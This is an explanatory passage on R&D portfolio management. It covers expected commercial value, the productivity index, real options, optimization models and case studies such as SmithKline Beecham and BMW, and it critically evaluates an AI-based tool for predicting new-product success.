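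Some of the researchers also had a commercial interest in the answer, because a finding that firms should not rely on a spreadsheet of net present values helps to sell alternatives. Cooper and Edgett's chapter refers readers to Stage-Gate International for NewProd, a model for estimating a new product's chance of commercial success. Cooper and Sommer present a scorecard they developed, and draw their examples partly from work with clients.

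The interest does not make the finding wrong. The Australian survey found a similar pattern and was led by two researchers who had not worked on the North American survey, although Kleinschmidt took part in both. Cooper also still supports financial measures. In 2023 Cooper and Sommer wrote of net present value that "the theory is right, but the data are often wrong". They recommend the productivity index, which is a project's risk-adjusted value divided by the scarce resource it still needs, and they recommend that the team update its estimates after each round of customer tests. Their scorecard combines this index with other criteria.

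### Evidence from sales and share prices

German innovation data allow researchers to study firms' portfolios without relying on managers' opinions of them. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, describes a study of firms in the Mannheim Innovation Panel that examined how many projects each firm funded, how selective it was and whether it released the money in steps. In an early plan for the analysis, Klingebiel, Adner and Rammer proposed measuring selectiveness by comparing the number of projects a firm stopped with the number it completed.

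Klingebiel and Rammer (2014), in *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management*, found that firms which spread their resources over a broader range of projects had higher sales of new products. This appeared to matter more than spending more on each project. Breadth helped more when firms were also selective, and the combination helped most in firms aiming for more novel products. They reason that having more projects gives a firm more chances of a success, and that stopping the ones that deteriorate controls costs.

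The German results can fit with the advice to run fewer projects, because a firm can start many projects cheaply and stop most of them before development, which keeps the number of expensive projects low. The results support that pattern more than they support a long list of half-staffed projects. Acme may have given up ten chances of a success when it put ten projects on hold, but its projects were badly understaffed.

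Sales of new products are a better outcome measure than a rating of the portfolio, but the study still compares firms that chose their own approach. Firms with better ideas may both fund more projects and sell more new products. It also measured how firms spread and withdrew resources, and did not compare scoring models with net present value. A firm could use either method to decide which projects to stop.

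Two single-industry studies that Kester and colleagues cite have a similar limit, because they examine what is in a portfolio and not how managers should choose it. In one, shareholders expected higher future cash flows from pharmaceutical companies that worked in several therapeutic categories but on a limited number of diseases. In the other, non-profit theatres were most successful when about a quarter of their innovations were radical. Both studies suggest that balance has some value, at least in those industries.

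Share prices are the most commercial test. *Making Portfolio Management More Effective* compares companies with best-practice portfolio management with the S&P 500 and a Dow Jones index of pharmaceutical companies, and reports what seems to be a strong association between excellent portfolio management and better share prices. Share prices are independent of managers' opinions, but they also respond to everything else a company does. A successful company can also more easily pay for an elaborate portfolio process, and others are more likely to regard its process as best practice.

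Together, these studies provide fairly good evidence for managing a portfolio systematically and stopping projects that deteriorate. The evidence against relying on financial ranking alone is weaker. The evidence for any particular alternative is weaker still, because the studies with better outcome measures did not compare methods.

### What the surveys leave open about optimization

The ratings provide almost no evidence about mathematical optimization, because at most eight of the 205 businesses could have relied mainly on it. Even if all eight did, their average rating would have had a margin of error of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The Australian and Brazilian questionnaires had no category for optimization either.

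The poor ratings of financial methods do not necessarily apply to optimization models. A model that maximizes total net present value depends on the same forecasts as a ranking by net present value, so bad forecasts would harm both. But the model also takes the budget into account, which a simple ranking does not. At Clay Products, a model using the same estimates could have found the four projects that were together worth more than the top two in the ranking.

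An optimization model does not have to use financial forecasts. Managers could set it to maximize the total score from a scoring model, with a minimum share of the budget for each strategic bucket. Such a model would combine scoring and strategic methods, the two kinds rated best in the surveys, but the surveys contain no evidence on whether a computer would combine them better than managers do in a meeting.

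## Ranking projects by financial value

Teams often calculate net present value as though the product were certain to work and to sell. Cooper (2023), in *Expected Commercial Value for New-Product Project Valuation When High Uncertainty Exists*, argues that the resulting figures are too optimistic to be credible. Expected commercial value deals with this by weighting a project's earnings by its chances of technical and commercial success and subtracting the cost of each stage. Cooper and colleagues found the method at English China Clay, the minerals supplier. In its simplest form, the formula is:

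Expected commercial value = (PV × Pcs − C) × Pts − D

- PV is today's value of everything the product would earn after launch if it sold well.
- Pcs is the probability of commercial success, assuming that the technology works.
- C is the cost of commercialization, which includes the launch and any new plant.
- Pts is the probability of technical success.
- D is the development cost still to come.

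The firm spends D first, whether or not the technology works. If it works, the firm spends C on the launch and then finds out whether customers buy the product. If it fails, the firm never spends C, so the formula multiplies C by Pts as well. All amounts are in today's money.

Take two projects, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| PV | 100 | 60 |
| Pcs | 0.5 | 0.8 |
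| C | 10 | 5 |
| Pts | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| Net present value if everything works | 82 | 52 |
| Expected commercial value | 16 | 35.7 |
| Expected commercial value ÷ D | 2.0 | 11.9 |

The expected commercial value of A is (100 × 0.5 − 10) × 0.6 − 8 = 16, and that of B is (60 × 0.8 − 5) × 0.9 − 3 = 35.7. A ranks well ahead on plain net present value. But it has only a 30% chance of reaching the market and selling, compared with 72% for B, and its expected commercial value is less than half of B's.

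English China Clay also multiplied PV by a rating of 1, 2 or 3 for the project's strategic importance. If managers gave A a 2 and B a 1, A's value would rise from 16 to 46 and overtake B's. Cooper and colleagues count this rating among the method's attractions. But raising a project's rating from 1 to 2 has the same effect as doubling its forecast earnings, and the calculated value is no longer an amount of money the firm can expect to make.

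### Paying for a project in stages

Managers can extend the formula to as many stages as a project has. Cooper's 2013 example is a risky project that would bring in $50 million, in today's money, if it succeeded. The last column below comes from working backwards from that sum, at each stage multiplying by the chance of success and then subtracting the cost.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of success | Value just before the stage |
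|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | $0.3 million | 50% | $5.2 million |
| Detailed investigation | $0.7 million | 60% | $10.9 million |
| Development | $3 million | 70% | $19.4 million |
| Commercialization | $3 million | 70% | $32.0 million |

The four chances multiply to 14.7%. A manager who multiplied the $50 million by 14.7% and subtracted the full $7 million of costs would value the project at $350,000 and probably reject it. That calculation assumes the firm spends the whole $7 million even if the first investigation fails. Half the time the firm would stop after spending $300,000, so its expected spending is about $2.2 million. The expected saving of $4.8 million is the entire difference between the two valuations.

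The higher figure is right only for a firm that actually stops failing projects. At one large consumer-goods company that Cooper and colleagues interviewed, an internal audit of 60 projects found that 88% slowed down for reviews but were never going to be stopped. For a company like that, $350,000 may be more accurate.

### Value for each scarce dollar

B is also much cheaper to develop than A, which matters when the budget is limited. The productivity index accounts for this by dividing a project's risk-adjusted value by the amount of the scarce resource it still needs. Cooper and colleagues saw it at an American medical products firm and a British nuclear firm, which both divided by the remaining R&D spending, as the last row of the table does for A and B. English China Clay, whose projects often needed expensive plant, divided expected commercial value by capital cost. Cooper and Sommer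 suggest that a firm short of staff can divide by the person-days needed to finish the project.

Ranking projects by this ratio and funding them from the top down is a simple form of mathematical optimization that aims to get the most total value from a fixed budget. If the firm could fund any fraction of a project and get the same fraction of its value, this method would always achieve the highest possible total.

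Ranking projects by the ratio of value to cost can leave money unspent when each project must be funded in full or not at all. Suppose a firm has $10 million and three candidates. One costs $6 million and is worth $18 million, and the other two cost $5 million and are worth $14 million each. The first has the highest ratio, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. The firm gets $18 million of value instead of the $28 million it would get by funding the other two. The loss is always smaller than the value of the first project that doesn't fit, so it is minor when each project is a small part of the budget. Cooper and colleagues tried the rule on random sets of projects and found that it worked very well.

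Ranking by productivity index also works at Clay Products, the disguised company that had six projects and a budget of $1.5 million a quarter. The three projects with the highest index cost $1.3 million together. The drilling fluid comes next but costs too much, so managers following the rule would skip it and fund the cosmetic-grade product, which uses up the remaining $200,000. Of the 64 possible combinations of projects, this set of four is the most valuable one the company could afford.

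Clay Products divided each project's value by its development cost per quarter, but the index should divide it by all the spending that remains. A project that needs $500,000 a quarter for two years takes four times as much from the budget as one that needs it for six months, yet both have the same cost per quarter.

A project's index also rises as the firm spends money on it, even if nobody learns anything new. Once project A has used $6 million of its $8 million development budget, its expected commercial value is $22 million and its index is 11, up from 2. The increase is correct because the firm cannot recover the $6 million, but managers should therefore compare a project's index with its planned path as well as with other projects. Cooper and Sommer illustrate this with a fictional project whose index starts at $16,700 per person-day and should climb steadily for a year. In month seven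 it falls because customers dislike the early prototypes and some tasks are taking too long, and managers call an immediate gate meeting.

Some managers told Cooper and colleagues of the opposite worry, that new projects always look better than those partway through development, whose faults have had time to appear. The inflated early estimates at Philips support this. An index that rises with spending happens to offset part of the new projects' advantage.

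The index handles one scarce resource at a time. A firm short of both chemists and factory time must calculate two ratios, which may rank its projects differently. The index also values each project separately, so it cannot show the risk that several projects will fail together. Measuring that risk requires a model with covariances.

One telecommunications hardware supplier ranked its projects separately by net present value, internal rate of return (the discount rate at which a project would break even) and strategic importance. It multiplied the two financial measures by the chance of technical success before ranking, then averaged each project's three ranks. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the top project, Alpha, has an adjusted net present value of 8, while the second, Epsilon, has 18. Epsilon's lead of 10 counts for one rank, as a lead of 0.1 would. The method is simple, but it discards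 much of the information in the estimates and ignores how much of the firm's scarce resources each project would use.

### Poor estimates at the moment of decision

Most criticism of financial ranking concerns the estimates. Cooper and colleagues report that reviews of finished projects suggested "highly inaccurate" forecasts of revenue and profit at the start of development, when firms commit serious money. Some firms' spreadsheets, with best cases, worst cases and sensitivity analyses, were so impressive that managers began to believe the projections.

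Cooper and colleagues call this problem "imaginary precision" and found it in virtually every portfolio model they studied, including scoring models and bubble diagrams. Small differences in any ranking are therefore unreliable, and the problem is a poor reason to replace financial estimates with scores.

An error changes a ranking only if it is large and differs between projects. Suppose project A's PV is really twice the forecast and B's is half. A's expected commercial value becomes 46 and its index 5.75, while B's fall to 14.1 and 4.7, so A now ranks first on both measures. Either error alone would reverse the order by expected commercial value, but not the order by index, because B costs so much less to develop.

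Errors of that size do happen. Forecasts at Procter & Gamble were off by about that much, and as Cooper and Sommer word it, they were too low, averaging less than half of what the products went on to earn. This is surprising because *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure*, for example, links overconfidence to forecasts that are too high. It traces the effect to tactical decisions that reduce demand, chiefly setting the price too high. Cooper and Sommer take the Procter & Gamble figure from a 2007 conference talk and draw no conclusion from the direction of the error, so the direction should not carry much weight.

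Forecasts can be too low on average even when most products fall short of them. Cooper's *Predicting New Product Success with AI* cites an Innovation Research Interchange study in which only 41% of approved projects met their profit targets. Suppose a firm forecasts a value of $1 million for each of ten products. If six turn out to be worth $500,000 each and four $4.25 million each, most have missed their forecasts, but the average value is twice the forecast.

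For ranking projects, the average error matters less than how much the errors vary. If every PV were twice the forecast, B would still rank far above A. The Procter & Gamble figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the company would have chosen the wrong projects. The lower accuracy of forecasts for novel products is a more serious problem.

A project is also more likely to rank near the top if its forecast is too high, so funded projects tend to fall short of their forecasts even when forecasts across all the projects considered are right on average.

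One executive objected to multiplying two very uncertain probabilities, arguing that it would always "unfairly punish the more venturesome projects". The multiplication is sound, because a product has to succeed on both counts, but small errors in the probabilities compound. If a cautious team sets both of A's probabilities a fifth too low, at 0.4 and 0.48, A's expected commercial value drops by 60%, from 16 to 6.4. The same caution reduces B's by 41%. The executive is right that pessimism hurts risky projects more, but optimism would also help them more for the same reason.

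Some estimates are difficult even with good data. Firms disagreed about whether a new product should be charged for sales it takes from an older one, since a competitor might have taken those sales anyway, and about whether it should be charged for using idle equipment. It is also hard to decide how many years of earnings to count. Many analysts stop at five or ten years, which undervalues products that sell slowly for a long time. At a discount rate of 10%, a product that earned $1 million a year forever would be worth $10 million, but a ten-year forecast would include only $6.1 million of that.

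ITT Industries, an American manufacturer, responded by postponing the financial analysis. Its project teams had been presenting full calculations of net present value and payback time at the earliest gates, based largely on speculation. Bold projects suffered because managers lacked the confidence to approve them. Management then switched the first few gates to qualitative criteria. Cooper, who describes the case, still thinks a firm needs a financial analysis before development begins. Postponing the analysis seems sensible, since a wrong decision costs little at an early gate and the estimates improve before the expensive decision to start development. But it doesn't help managers at a portfolio review, who have to compare early projects with late ones.

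### Real options

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later with a project or other asset. For example, a firm with a promising coating can stop the work, wait for a rival's results, build a bigger factory or develop more products from the same chemistry. Expected commercial value includes only the right to stop at fixed points. A full real options analysis can also value waiting and expanding, often using mathematics developed for financial options. These calculations usually need an estimate of how much the project's value will fluctuate. Analysts can estimate this for a share from its past prices, but an unfinished coating has no price history. Cooper describes the methods as mathematically complex and perhaps not for everyone.

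Few firms use real options. In a 2000 survey of 451 senior executives by the consultancy Bain, reported in *CFO* magazine, 9% used them. That year 32% of users abandoned the technique, compared with an average of 11% for all the management tools in the survey. In a 2002 survey of 205 finance chiefs at Fortune 1,000 companies, also reported in *CFO*, 11.4% used real options and 85.1% used sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a result changes when an estimate does. Saadi, Baker and Dutta (2023), in *Management views on real options in capital budgeting*, found that 36 of 214 Canadian firms used real options, making them the least used of nine techniques. Horn, Kjærland and colleagues (2015), in *The use of real option theory in Scandinavia's largest companies*, found that 6% of the finance chiefs who responded used real options, while 74% used net present value.

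Managers in Canada and Scandinavia gave a lack of expertise or familiarity as the main reason for not using real options analysis. The Scandinavian users were more often in energy and biotechnology, and in companies that spent heavily on R&D, so the overall figures may understate use in the laboratories where options matter most. These surveys also asked mainly about formal analysis of capital spending. A firm that stops weak projects at its gate reviews benefits from its most valuable option, the option to abandon a project, without calculating its value.

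### What careful valuation gained SmithKline Beecham

The pharmaceutical company SmithKline Beecham provides the strongest case for financial analysis. In 1993 it began trying to make its funding decisions better and less political. Sharpe and Keelin (1998) explain in *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* that the information for these decisions came largely from project champions, who were competing for money. Champions have a strong incentive to supply high forecasts, and ranking projects by financial value would reward them for doing so.

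The company responded by separating the valuation of projects from the choice between them. According to a summary by R&D Today, analysts used decision trees to produce an upper and a lower value for each project, and a selection panel debated these values until everyone was satisfied. An independent group of internal consultants then assembled a portfolio and presented it to the panel, which could discuss the whole set without reopening arguments about individual projects. People in the company accepted the valuations as fair, and the new portfolio had a projected return on assets three times as high as before.

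In *Making Portfolio Management More Effective*, the consultant Michael Menke puts the gain at $2.6 billion in expected value, for an effort that cost several million dollars. Menke also cites a case study he co-wrote, in which an oil company gained about $1 billion for around $1 million. As he points out, these are gains in expected value. What a company finally earns also depends on the people who make and sell its products, so it is almost impossible to say how much of the realized value came from portfolio management.

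The $2.6 billion figure is also weak evidence that the company earned more. If a firm selects projects by their estimated value, the estimated value of its portfolio will rise even if the estimates are worthless. Managers who gave twenty projects random values and chose the top eight would also report a large improvement. The figure does show that the company changed its plans a lot.

Even so, the effort cost little compared with the money at stake. If only 1% of the reported gain was real, SmithKline Beecham got $26 million for the several million it spent. This is a better argument for careful valuation than the full reported gain, because it doesn't depend on most of that gain being real.

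Financial estimates can also be easier to challenge than ratings. A panel can ask a project's champion why sales should reach $40 million, and five years later it can check whether they did. A rating of 8 out of 10 for market attractiveness usually includes a sales forecast too, but nobody can see that forecast or compare it with the results. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (2001) found poor portfolios at finance-led firms, but in 1997 they had listed the weaknesses of the methods that maximize value and still concluded that firms could not do without them.

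### Estimates made with AI

Some firms now hope that AI will improve the estimates. The LEGO Group, where Sommer works, uses machine learning to analyse trends and predict product growth from public data such as likes and clicks on popular videos. Cooper and Sommer do not report how accurate the predictions have been, but they write that using big data early in development can triple the success rate of new products. That is possible only for firms whose products would otherwise succeed at most a third of the time, well below the 60% average for launched products.

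Cooper developed AI-PRISM, a tool that runs on the commercial AI service Perplexity Pro and estimates a project's chance of commercial success. The project team uploads its business case, and the AI searches the web for missing information, scores the project on 20 questions and converts the total into a probability. It also lists the project's strengths, weaknesses and next steps. For a water bottle with a built-in sensor and replaceable flavour pods, it recommended going ahead with conditions, including customer research and limited pilots to test whether people would keep buying the pods.

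Cooper tested AI-PRISM on 13 projects that groups of five to eight managers had already scored. AI-PRISM's repeated scores for the same project had an average standard deviation of 5.7%, compared with 17.5% among the managers' scores. Cooper then gave the projects to DeepSeek, another AI model. AI-PRISM's predictions accounted for 96.8% of the variation in DeepSeek's (the R²), while the managers' scores accounted for only about 30% of the variation in either model's predictions. Cooper concludes that this second opinion "appears to validate AI-PRISM".

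The test did not compare any of the predictions with market results, so it does not show that the models were accurate. Two models that read the same business cases, and probably learned from much of the same published research, can agree with each other and both be wrong. Consistency does not show accuracy either, since a model that gave every project 65 out of 100 would be perfectly consistent. The managers may have disagreed with the models because they were careless, or because they knew things about their customers that were not in the business cases.

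Even an accurate probability would solve only part of the problem, since expected commercial value also needs a forecast of earnings. Cooper recommends putting the tool's probability into this formula:

Expected commercial value = probability of success × PV − (D + C)

An earlier account, PDMA's *AI-PRISM* (February 2025), contains the same formula but combines scores from the AI and six managers to get the probability. Both versions subtract all the costs, even when the firm would have stopped the project early. For the four-stage project above, the formula gives $350,000, the figure Cooper rejected in 2013 as far too low. A firm using AI-PRISM on a risky project would do better to put its estimate into the staged calculation.

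Cooper also cites a 2024 study that Cooper co-wrote, which found that no American or European firm had entrusted these decisions to AI or planned to. AI models have improved greatly since then, so neither that finding nor the test on 13 projects is a good guide to what current models could do. Cooper considers it impractical to wait five years or more for the results of new products. But a firm that has kept its old business cases could have a current model forecast those projects' sales without access to later information, then compare both its forecasts and the original ones with actual sales.

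## Why firms rarely use mathematical optimization

Once a firm has estimated the value and cost of each project, a computer can quickly find the most valuable set it can afford. Twenty projects form 1,048,576 possible portfolios, and a laptop can check them all in seconds. Yet the interviews and surveys found hardly any firms that choose their R&D projects this way. The obstacles are probably the information a firm has to supply first and how its managers would have to act on the answer, not computing power.

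### What an optimizer needs

An optimizer needs an objective, which is the quantity to maximize, and constraints, which rule out portfolios the firm cannot or will not carry out. *Balancing and optimizing a portfolio of R&D projects* (2001) sets out a model with constraints on capital, headcount and strategic intent, among others. Mathematicians call this a multidimensional knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items into a bag that limits both weight and volume. A simple version for 20 projects is:

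Maximize v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₂₀x₂₀

Budget limit: c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₂₀x₂₀ ≤ money available

Staff limit: h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + h₂₀x₂₀ ≤ people available

Each x is 1 if the firm funds the project and 0 if it doesn't. v is the project's value, c is its cost, and h is the number of people it needs. The firm has to estimate 60 numbers, and good business cases should already contain most of them.

A mean-variance model, which Harry Markowitz devised in 1952 for investors in shares, requires a mean and a variance for each project and a covariance, a measure of how two projects' returns move together, for every pair. For 20 projects, the firm must supply 20 means, 20 variances and 190 covariances, or 230 estimates in all, and for 40 projects it must supply 860.

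If the firm instead estimates each project's response to three shared influences, it needs 60 numbers rather than 190 covariances. This also prevents guesses about pairs from contradicting each other. Suppose a manager puts the correlation between projects A and B at 0.9, between A and C at 0.9, and between B and C at 0.5. These guesses sound reasonable individually but are impossible together, because if A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.62.

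### How small errors move large sums

Two projects are enough to show how a mean-variance model reacts to its inputs. Suppose both have the same variance and a correlation of r, and the firm puts a share w of its money into the first and the rest into the second. The model maximizes:

Expected return − ½ × risk aversion × portfolio variance

Risk aversion is a number the firm chooses to express how much return it would give up for a lower variance. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best share:

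w = 1/2 + d / (2k(1 − r))

Here d is the first project's expected return minus the second's, and k is risk aversion times the variance of one project. With k = 1, the best share of the first project is:

| Difference in expected return (d) | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.05 | 75% | 52.5% |

Splitting a budget between two unrelated projects reduces risk a lot, so the best split stays close to half and half. When the projects are nearly identical, splitting hardly reduces risk, and the best split depends on the small difference in their expected returns. A change of ten percentage points in that difference then moves half the budget from one project to the other, and forecasts for new products are usually off by much more than that.

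However, a large error in the split may cause only a small loss. If the two projects have equal returns and the firm puts 75% into one of them, the loss is equivalent to about 0.6 percentage points of return, so the people working on the projects would notice the instability more than the shareholders would. The loss is small because the projects are close substitutes, which is also why the split is unstable.

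### Optimized portfolios of stocks

Researchers can test how much estimation errors matter in stock markets, where they can check an optimized portfolio against the returns that followed. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 models, consisting of the mean-variance model and its extensions, with the rule of dividing money equally among the available assets. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, or the amount of trading required.

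The models failed because they had too little data. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of returns, but with 25 assets the basic mean-variance model would need around 3,000 months, or 250 years, before it could be expected to beat dividing the money equally among them. With 50 assets, it would need about 6,000 months.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), illustrates the problem with two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. The best split is half and half. If an investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the model puts 635% of the money into that asset and −535% into the other, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The portfolio would then have a volatility of about 26%, but its expected return would still be 8%.

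A firm can't fund a project by −535%, and ruling out negative amounts improves the results of optimization. DeMiguel and colleagues found that models which ruled out negative holdings did much better than those which only tried to adjust for estimation error, though still not reliably better than equal shares. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) explains that a ban on negative holdings has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances, so it partly corrects the estimates. It also cites a 1993 finding that errors in expected returns do roughly ten times as much damage as comparable errors in variances. Dropping the 190 covariances would therefore save a firm a lot of work but wouldn't remove the errors in expected returns, which are the most harmful.

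The result for stocks has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023 and again found no strategy that won on every dataset. For a set of ten industries plus the whole American market, the basic mean-variance portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 with hindsight but 0.06 when it used only past data, compared with 0.22 for equal shares. However, more strategies beat equal shares than in the original study, some by a wide margin. On a set of 24 portfolios, most of them grouped by company size and valuation, the basic mean-variance portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal shares.

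Estimates are harder to make for research projects than for stocks because projects have no price history. A firm has to rely on judgement and on past projects that were never quite the same as the new one.

But a firm also has more to gain from choosing well than an investor in shares does. Investors bid up the price of a promising share until its expected return is close to that of similar shares. Nobody does this for a firm's internal projects, so the same list can include both good and bad ones. DeMiguel and colleagues expect optimization to beat an equal split when the data series is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split. A firm with 20 projects lacks the long data series but may well meet the other two conditions.

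Dividing resources equally is also a poor fallback for a laboratory. An investor can split a fund equally among 20 stocks at little cost, but a firm that split its staff equally among 20 projects would end up like Acme, with every project late. The nearest equivalent of the equal-shares rule would be to pick eight plausible projects and staff them properly.

The value of a project also depends on what else the firm is doing, much more than the value of a share depends on what else a small investor owns. *Valuing R&D Projects in a Portfolio* studied how the market value of drug companies changed when a drug failed in phase III, the last and largest round of clinical trials before approval. A project was worth less to a company that had other projects aimed at the same market, or many projects that needed the same development resources. A model that gives each project a fixed value leaves out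 these effects, and including them requires still more estimates.

### The BMW case

*Selecting R&D Projects at BMW* (2001), by Christoph Loch and three co-authors, describes how the German car maker tried an optimization model in an R&D group that worked on technology at the predevelopment stage. The group had previously relied on experience and evaluated each project in isolation.

For each of several chosen criteria, the model compared the performance the group wanted from a future technology with the performance of the current one, rather than forecasting profits. The objective was to choose projects that would make the gaps as small as possible.

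This is better than judging projects one at a time. Suppose, for example, that an engine is 10 points short of its fuel economy target and 6 points short of its noise target, and the group can afford two of three projects.

| Project | Fuel economy gained | Noise reduction gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points | 0 |
| B | 6 points | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 points |

Judged separately, A and B are the best projects. Together they close the fuel economy gap with 2 points to spare but leave the noise gap at 6. A and C are the better pair because they leave gaps of 4 and 1, a total of 5.

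The BMW group adopted the model and continued to use it. Loch and colleagues report that it made project selection more transparent and led to better decisions, and they consider the implementation a success. But the group did not use the model for constrained optimization, its intended purpose. Managers kept the model's structure and selected the projects themselves.

They would have lost little by doing this in the invented example, because anyone can see from the table that A and B do nothing about noise. Most of the benefit comes from agreeing on the criteria and filling in the table. The solver helps only when there are too many projects and limits for a person to track.

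Loch and colleagues think such partial adoption resulted from the difficulty of technology transfer, whereas the usual explanation is that the model left out something important, such as uncertainty or fit with strategy, and that researchers should refine it. Besides the equations, a firm that takes over a model from academics needs unwritten know-how, such as how to tell when an odd result comes from a bad input. People acquire this by repeatedly working through problems together, and neither the academics nor the BMW group had much time. The group therefore took the parts that gave the most benefit for the least effort.

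This explanation fits the facts, but so does the one it is meant to replace, since a model that left out uncertainty would also have been more useful as a table than for making decisions. The evidence comes from one group at one company, and the people who introduced the model also wrote the account. If they are right, a firm with its own specialists and several years to work on it should end up optimizing, but the BMW case cannot show whether it would.

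BMW was open to using optimization to plan its factories. *Strategic Planning of BMW's Global Production Network* describes a model that assigns products to the company's factories around the world over 12 years and calculates the investment each site needs in body assembly, paint shops and final assembly. Optimization probably suited the factories better than R&D partly because a car maker knows a paint shop's cost and capacity far better than it knows what an unproven technology will achieve.

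### Tests on real projects in 1973

In *Analytical Effectiveness of Mathematical Models for R&D Project Selection* (1973), William Souder of the University of Pittsburgh tested whether optimization models would have chosen projects well. He built four mathematical programming models based on ones in the literature, collected the planning data for 30 actual R&D projects, and used the models to decide which projects to select and how much to spend on each.

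Souder compared the results with three other ways of dividing the money: a simple pro rata split, management's actual allocation, and the best possible allocation in hindsight, based on which projects had succeeded. A model that cannot beat the pro rata split adds nothing, and the gap to the hindsight allocation shows how much even a good model loses by not knowing the future.

Souder concluded that the models may be effective decision aids if managers use them at the right point in a project's life and choose a model that suits their objectives. He did not conclude that the models generally outperformed management. With 30 projects, two or three lucky successes could change the methods' ranking.

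In *Utility and Perceived Acceptability of R&D Project Selection Models*, published later the same year, Souder tested three forms of model that maximize expected value in five organizations. A model had high utility if it could produce a more valuable portfolio than the one the managers had chosen, judged by profit, return on investment, money spent on failures and money left unspent. Souder also asked whether the managers would be willing to adopt each model.

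One of the three models had high utility in all five organizations, but managers found it acceptable in only two. Utility was not an important consideration when they decided whether to adopt a model. The models did not typically have high utility, and Souder judged them largely irrelevant to the development projects he studied, so the managers were right to be sceptical of most of the models. But in three organizations they also turned down a model that would have improved on their own choices, at least by Souder's measures.

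### Where optimization has worked

Some firms have adopted optimization models and kept them. *Maximizing R&D portfolio value* (2005), by Kolisch, Meyer and Mohr, describes a model used to optimize the R&D portfolio of a large pharmaceutical company. A company could in principle schedule every task of every project, but collecting and processing the data takes too much effort to be practical, so the model uses aggregated figures. It includes each project's value and the competition between projects for scarce resources.

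Aggregated figures are accurate enough if a project uses people at a steady rate. For example, a project that needs 24 months of a chemist's time over two years would occupy one chemist throughout. The self-cleaning coating would not fit this assumption, because it would need a small team at first and a large one in development. Kolisch and colleagues therefore recommend the model only for industries where projects need resources evenly over their duration.

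In *Methodology for increasing the adoption of R & D project selection models* (1973), Souder, Maher and colleagues report three more successes. They first measured managers' attitudes and studied how the organization worked, then developed a form of model that suited it. In all three cases, attitudes changed from negative to positive and the organization adopted a model for long-term use. Souder found most models unacceptable that same year, so the way a model is introduced seems to matter a great deal.

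Lienland (2016), in *The Implementation of a Cash-Flow-Based Mathematical R&D Project Selection Model*, worked with a car parts supplier on a model for choosing customer projects and studied the barriers to using it at two levels of the organization. The model was workable at the operating level, but using it higher up would take a major effort because of the variety of products and the complexity of the firm.

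The people who built these models also reported the results, and a team whose client abandoned its model has less reason to publish. The successes still show that firms can optimize R&D portfolios in practice. Both the pharmaceutical model and the operating-level model at the car parts supplier dealt with a manageable problem, either because the builders had simplified the data or because the model covered a limited part of the firm.

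### Four explanations for non-use

The most common explanation is poor inputs. Demel (2010), in *Robust project portfolio management and optimal budget*, calls a lack of data the main reason optimization failed in this field. The best direct evidence comes from a research team at Northwestern University, which studied project selection in three large industrial firms and two government laboratories in the late 1960s. Its *Final Report on a Series of Studies on the Design Requirements* (1970) concludes that most R&D organizations did not collect or even record much of the information an analysis would need.

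At one of the firms, a maker of capital goods, the Northwestern team introduced a computer program that combined estimates of a project's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The program analyzed risk and did not choose the portfolio, but it needed inputs similar to those for optimization. Sixty-nine people used it in 105 evaluations that took each participant one and a half to two hours. Nearly all the staff in a pilot run welcomed the chance to state how uncertain they were, but many found it extremely difficult to turn their intuitions into numbers. Of the 64 users the team later questioned, 27 said they had no adequate way to get the further information they wanted. Often it did not exist, and sometimes the people who had it did not want to share it.

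Poor inputs are a convincing reason to avoid a mean-variance model, but they cannot fully explain why firms avoid the simpler knapsack model, which needs no better forecasts than the financial rankings they already use. A better explanation is that optimization may gain them little. At Clay Products, ranking projects by productivity index already produced the best set the budget allowed.

Another explanation is that firms have several goals and an optimizer needs one objective. Managers can limit this problem by turning the other goals into constraints. If the managers of the coatings unit required at least one project that takes three years or more, the optimizer would replace the new colours of house paint with the ship coating. The managers would also learn that, by their own estimates, this requirement costs them $0.8 million, which a bubble diagram would not show.

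Executives may find it harder to agree on goals than to express them as a formula. *Multi-Attribute Investment Decisions* asked Canadian top executives and R&D managers to judge 60 hypothetical projects that differed in resource needs, expected payoff and risk. A simple linear formula fitted the judgements well, so an optimizer could in principle use such a formula as its objective. But executives differed in how they traded off risk and return. A leadership team would have to settle those differences before it ran the model, whereas in a meeting it can approve a project that each member likes for a different reason.

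The timing of decisions may also discourage firms. A basic optimization model chooses a whole portfolio at once, but projects reach their gates on different dates and new proposals keep arriving. Decisions may also be spread across an organization. *Diffuse Decision-Making in Hierarchical Organizations* (Shumway, Maher and colleagues, 1975) found that participation in funding applied research at a federal organization was spread over different levels, places and times. In such an organization, nobody can carry out the whole portfolio that the model chooses.

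A model that plans for every later decision quickly becomes unmanageable. If each of 20 projects can be in any of five stages or stopped, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible combinations. A firm could instead rerun a simple model at each quarterly review, using the latest estimates, but the answer may change a lot from one quarter to the next, as in the two-project example. Gelmini and Uberti assume that trading shares costs half a percent of the amount traded. Moving a team of chemists halfway through a project costs far more, so a usable model would have to include the cost of changing plans.

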